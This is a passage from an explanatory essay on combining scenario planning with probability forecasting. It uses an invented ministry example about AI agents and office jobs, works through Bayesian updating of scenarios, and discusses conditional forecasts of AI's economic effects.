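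Adding the monitoring plan removes most of the dispute. It has the best average whenever the chance is between about 12 and 94 per cent, so both people can now support it. Someone had to think of this robust plan, because a decision rule applied to the original two plans could not have found it. The example assumes that monitoring gives enough warning. The plan would be worth much less in a lake that turns without any sign.

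### What each method needs and how it fails

Each of these trials compares methods on a single task, and the tasks suit some methods better than others. The table shows what each method can contribute to forecasting a large change of unknown form.

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Magnitude, timing or form | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | A quantity with a long, steady record | A projected value and an error range | Magnitude, and roughly timing | The trend breaks, or the measure stops working |
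| Probability forecasts | Clear questions and several good forecasters | A probability for each defined event | Timing and magnitude, and form only where a question names it | Nobody asks about the event that matters |
| Scenario planning | Varied participants and a plan to test | A few contrasting futures | Form | Vivid futures seem too likely, or officials never act on them |
| Robust decision making | Several plans and a usable model | The conditions in which a plan fails | Magnitude and form, within the model | The model omits what happens |
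| Signposts and triggers | An indicator that moves early and a response that is ready | A rule for when to act | Timing | The warning comes too late, or people move the trigger |
| General-purpose preparation | A list of functions that many events would require | Staff, supplies and legal powers | None, but it makes knowing the form less important | One familiar threat shapes the whole list |

Scenario planning is the only method in the table whose main purpose is to suggest forms of change nobody has considered, but it cannot show which one is coming. Probability forecasters are good at tracking what is coming, but somebody has to tell them what to track. That is the main argument for combining the two.

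### Question clusters

Herman Kahn said scenarios offer "ersatz experience" of things that have never happened (Axios, *A new science of prediction*, 2020). Forecasters rely instead on real experience, such as how often governments fall. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021; first published in Foreign Affairs in 2020) proposes combining scenarios with forecasting. Planners write scenarios for the distant future, then ask what people would see in the next year or two if the world were heading towards each one. They turn the answers into clusters of short-term questions, and forecasters give each question a probability.

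In this example, which uses invented numbers, a ministry wants to know whether AI agents will leave many office workers needing benefits. It writes three scenarios for 2030. In Assistants, agents help office workers and few lose their jobs. In Replacement, firms get rid of whole categories of office worker. In Backlash, accidents and lawsuits make firms give up on agents. Officials put the chances at 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and assume for now that one of the three must happen.

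They then write four questions that will resolve by the end of 2027 and estimate the chance of a "yes" to each question in each scenario. A question's overall chance of a "yes" is the average of its chances in the three scenarios, weighted by how likely each scenario is.

| Question | Yes, if Assistants | Yes, if Replacement | Yes, if Backlash | Yes, overall | Chance of Replacement after a yes | Chance of Replacement after a no |
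|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will one of the ten largest employers cut a tenth of its office staff and cite AI? | 10% | 60% | 15% | 26% | 69% | 16% |
| Will over 40% of firms use agents for customer service? | 60% | 80% | 15% | 57% | 42% | 14% |
| Will a regulator suspend a widely used agent? | 10% | 10% | 60% | 20% | 15% | 34% |
| Will advertisements for junior office jobs fall by a quarter? | 20% | 70% | 15% | 34% | 62% | 14% |

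Now suppose that job advertisements do fall by a quarter. Bayes' rule gives the new chance of each scenario:

chance of scenario after a yes = (chance of scenario before × chance of yes in that scenario) / overall chance of yes

For Replacement, this is (0.30 × 0.70) / 0.34, or about 62 per cent. Assistants falls from 50 to 29 per cent, and Backlash from 20 to 9.

The officials can update the chances of their scenarios before the question resolves. If forecasters raise their probability of a fall in advertisements from 34 to 50 per cent, the chance of Replacement becomes about 38 per cent, halfway between its value after a yes and its value after a no. This works only if the estimates for each scenario still seem right. If forecasters had started at 50 per cent, their forecast would have conflicted with the officials' table, which gives 34. The officials would then have either underrated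 one of the scenarios or misjudged what would happen in it.

A cluster also shows which questions are worth asking. Suppose the ministry will hire extra claims staff if the chance of Replacement rises above 50 per cent. A yes to the question about staff cuts or the one about job advertisements would raise it that far, but no answer about customer service or a suspended agent could do so alone. The ministry should therefore concentrate on the questions about the job market.

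The calculation goes wrong if officials treat related questions as separate evidence. Suppose one of the large employers also announces cuts. If the two questions are independent within each scenario, a second update raises the probability of Replacement from 62 to about 90 per cent. But a recession could cause both events, and employers might find it convenient to blame AI. If the cuts almost always follow a fall in advertisements, whatever the scenario, the announcement adds hardly anything and the probability stays near 62 per cent. The questions in the cluster can't determine where between those figures the probability lies, so the ministry has to judge.

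### The procedure from RAND and Metaculus

In 2026 RAND and Metaculus published a more detailed procedure, which they call integrated strategic forecasting. It brings together project managers, subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results, and it has five steps:

1. They define the topic, the aims and the period.
2. They write scenarios in the usual way, break each one down into the forces behind it and the signals that would show those forces at work, and turn the signals into questions with resolution rules.
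3. They arrange the questions on a map that shows which signal and which force each one belongs to, and decide which matter most.
4. They carry the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios. When a question resolves in a surprising way, they check the assumptions behind the scenario again.
5. They brief policymakers on the changed scenarios and repeat the exercise, ideally in time with the organisation's own planning.

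In the second step, planners choose questions by their value of information, or how much the answer would help someone decide. A signal scores highly if it is both important to the policy and uncertain. In the invented cluster, the question on customer service has the overall chance closest to 50 per cent, which makes it the most uncertain of the four, but it scores low because neither answer would change what the ministry does.

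RAND and Metaculus applied the procedure to the question of how the AI landscape will change now that companies sell AI agents as desktop products. AI tools from Metaculus drew up the map of questions. The exercise shows that people can carry out the steps on a fast-moving subject, but it does not show that a ministry following them would be better prepared.

According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026), many organisations fail to build what they learn from scenarios into their strategic decisions. Sarma and colleagues doubt that the habit of using forecasts will spread by itself, and think senior officials will have to direct it. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, present forecasting as a supplement to the scenario work that intelligence analysts already do,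 which may make it easier to introduce.

Cost used to be a good reason not to forecast many questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that hiring a team of superforecasters for a problem took weeks and thousands of dollars, whereas AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. A ministry could therefore have AI forecast several hundred questions every day. People would still need to write scenarios that differ enough from one another and decide what the early signs of each would be.

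### Forecasts that depend on a scenario

Planners can also ask what would follow if a scenario came true. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked this of academic economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. They described three levels of AI ability that the world might reach by 2030:

- slow, in which AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day;
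- moderate, in which it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can;
- rapid, in which it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

An ability counted only if an AI system could use it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios did not specify how fast firms would adopt such systems.

Each person made ordinary forecasts, then forecasts for each scenario, and then gave each scenario a probability. The average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61.4 per cent. Yet the median person in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, only modestly above the usual official and private forecasts of about 2 per cent. If progress was rapid, the economists expected growth of 3.5 per cent by 2050, with 55 per cent of adults in work or looking for it, down from 62 per cent.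 Experts attributed about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

Asking forecasters how likely a change is and what they expect with and without it separates disagreement about the change's probability from disagreement about its effects. An ordinary forecast mixes the two. Suppose two economists, Ana and Ben, both expect growth of 3.5 per cent if AI progress is rapid and 2 per cent if it isn't. Ana gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance and Ben gives it 40, so their overall forecasts are 2.15 and 2.6 per cent. If rapid progress arrives, they will agree. Suppose instead that both give it a 25 per cent chance and still expect 2 per cent growth without it, but Ana expects 2.5 per cent with it and Ben expects 6. Their overall forecasts are then about 2.1 and 3 per cent, and if rapid progress arrives they will be 3.5 percentage points apart.

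Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long run mostly because they have different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will come. Some economists had supposed the opposite. If the finding is right, better measurements of AI ability will not settle the argument about jobs, so a ministry planning help for workers should also watch wages and vacancies.

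Conditional forecasts could also be more useful to people who have to act. Sarma and colleagues think that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because a 20 per cent chance of some event does not show whether a given policy would change that chance. They want forecasters to estimate how different investments or diplomatic choices would change the path of AI. Karger and colleagues did something similar with the economy, asking how each of six policies would change growth and the size of the workforce, both in general and if AI progress was rapid.

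Such answers are easy to misread as causal claims. Forecasters might well say that an AI disaster is more likely in the year after a government passes an emergency AI law, even if they don't think the law would cause one. Governments tend to pass emergency laws when something is already going wrong. If the answer is meant to guide a decision, forecasters have to be asked what the law would change if everything before it were the same.

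Conditional forecasts are also hard to grade. If AI progress turns out to be slow, nobody will know whether the forecasts that assumed rapid progress were any good. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the open challenges for AI forecasters, whose success so far has been on ordinary questions.

### How little testing the combinations have had

Few of these combinations have been tested against outcomes. The merged training module at the Good Judgment Project probably comes closest, but it combined ways of teaching people to forecast rather than ways of planning. Many forecasts that matter for AI will not resolve for years, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

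Researchers have long neglected to evaluate scenario planning, one of the methods being combined. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 23 ways to build scenarios, few of which anyone has tested. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research on scenario planning and found too little work on how it influences policy. Scenarios are hard to evaluate partly because their benefits are indirect. The National Academy of Public Administration (2016) notes that a forecast is valuable if it is accurate, while scenarios are supposed to improve people's ability to notice change, which is much harder to measure.

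Some researchers doubt that experiments can help, because a laboratory removes the complexity that scenarios are meant to address. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that the effect of a scenario exercise comes from all its parts and its setting together, but they think experimenters can still learn something by testing the parts. Researchers could use the simulated fishery to test a combination. They could give some teams scenarios, some teams forecasts and some teams a cluster that joins them, then add a shock that appears in none of the materials and compare how much of the fishery survives.

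### Should scenarios have probabilities?

A question cluster needs a probability for each scenario, but many scenario planners refuse to give one, as the British government's AI team did. Sarma and colleagues take a middle position, advising officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios but not to optimise a plan around a single estimate. They want planners to spend less time debating precise probabilities and more time on futures that are plausible, serious and demanding, especially those for which nobody has prepared. For example, they argue that a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 deserves a full plan even if people think it unlikely.

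Lempert (2012), in *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses*, writes that scenarios are meant to let people make statements about the future "that claim less confidence than do predictions". Attaching a percentage to a scenario would undo that. Derbyshire and colleagues object more fundamentally, arguing that probabilities are legitimate only when someone can list every possibility, as with a pack of cards. Events that nobody listed keep happening, and there is more room for them over 20 years than over one.

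The practical objection to leaving out probabilities is that planners then can't set priorities. Suppose a ministry has ten scenarios, and a written response plan costs £100,000 for each. It can write all ten for £1 million without asking which scenario is most likely. But if the staff and equipment to carry out each plan cost £50 million and the budget is £100 million, the ministry can afford to prepare for only two. Preparing for the two worst would be foolish if both were almost impossible, but ruling them out for that reason means using probabilities. Sarma and colleagues already make a rough judgement of probability when they use the word "plausible". Their advice is therefore sound for writing plans, which they mainly discuss, but incomplete for deciding which plans to fund.

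The invented cluster shows how serious the objection from Derbyshire and colleagues is. The officials assumed that one of their three scenarios must happen. Suppose they now allow a 20 per cent chance of something else, and reduce Assistants to 40 per cent, Replacement to 24 and Backlash to 16. When job advertisements fall by a quarter, they need to know how likely that fall was in the "something else" future, which nobody can estimate because nobody has described that future. If the likelihood was 10 per cent, the chance of Replacement rises to 58 per cent and the ministry hires its extra staff. If it was 90 per cent, the chance of Replacement rises only to 37 per cent and the ministry does not hire them.

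One partial solution is for the officials to report how strongly the evidence favours one scenario over another, and leave the starting probabilities to each reader. A fall in advertisements is 3.5 times as likely in Replacement as in Assistants (70 per cent against 20). An official who had thought Replacement a fifth as likely as Assistants should now think it about 0.7 times as likely, and one who had thought them equally likely should now favour Replacement by 3.5 to 1. People who disagree about the probability of either scenario can still agree on that ratio, which doesn't depend on what other scenarios are possible.

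When deciding what to spend money on, planners can ask about outcomes instead of scenarios. The ministry needs extra claims staff if claims double, whatever the reason. Claims will either double at some point by 2030 or not, so forecasters can estimate the probability of a doubling without listing every possible cause. The ministry can then compare that estimate with the probability at which hiring the staff would break even.
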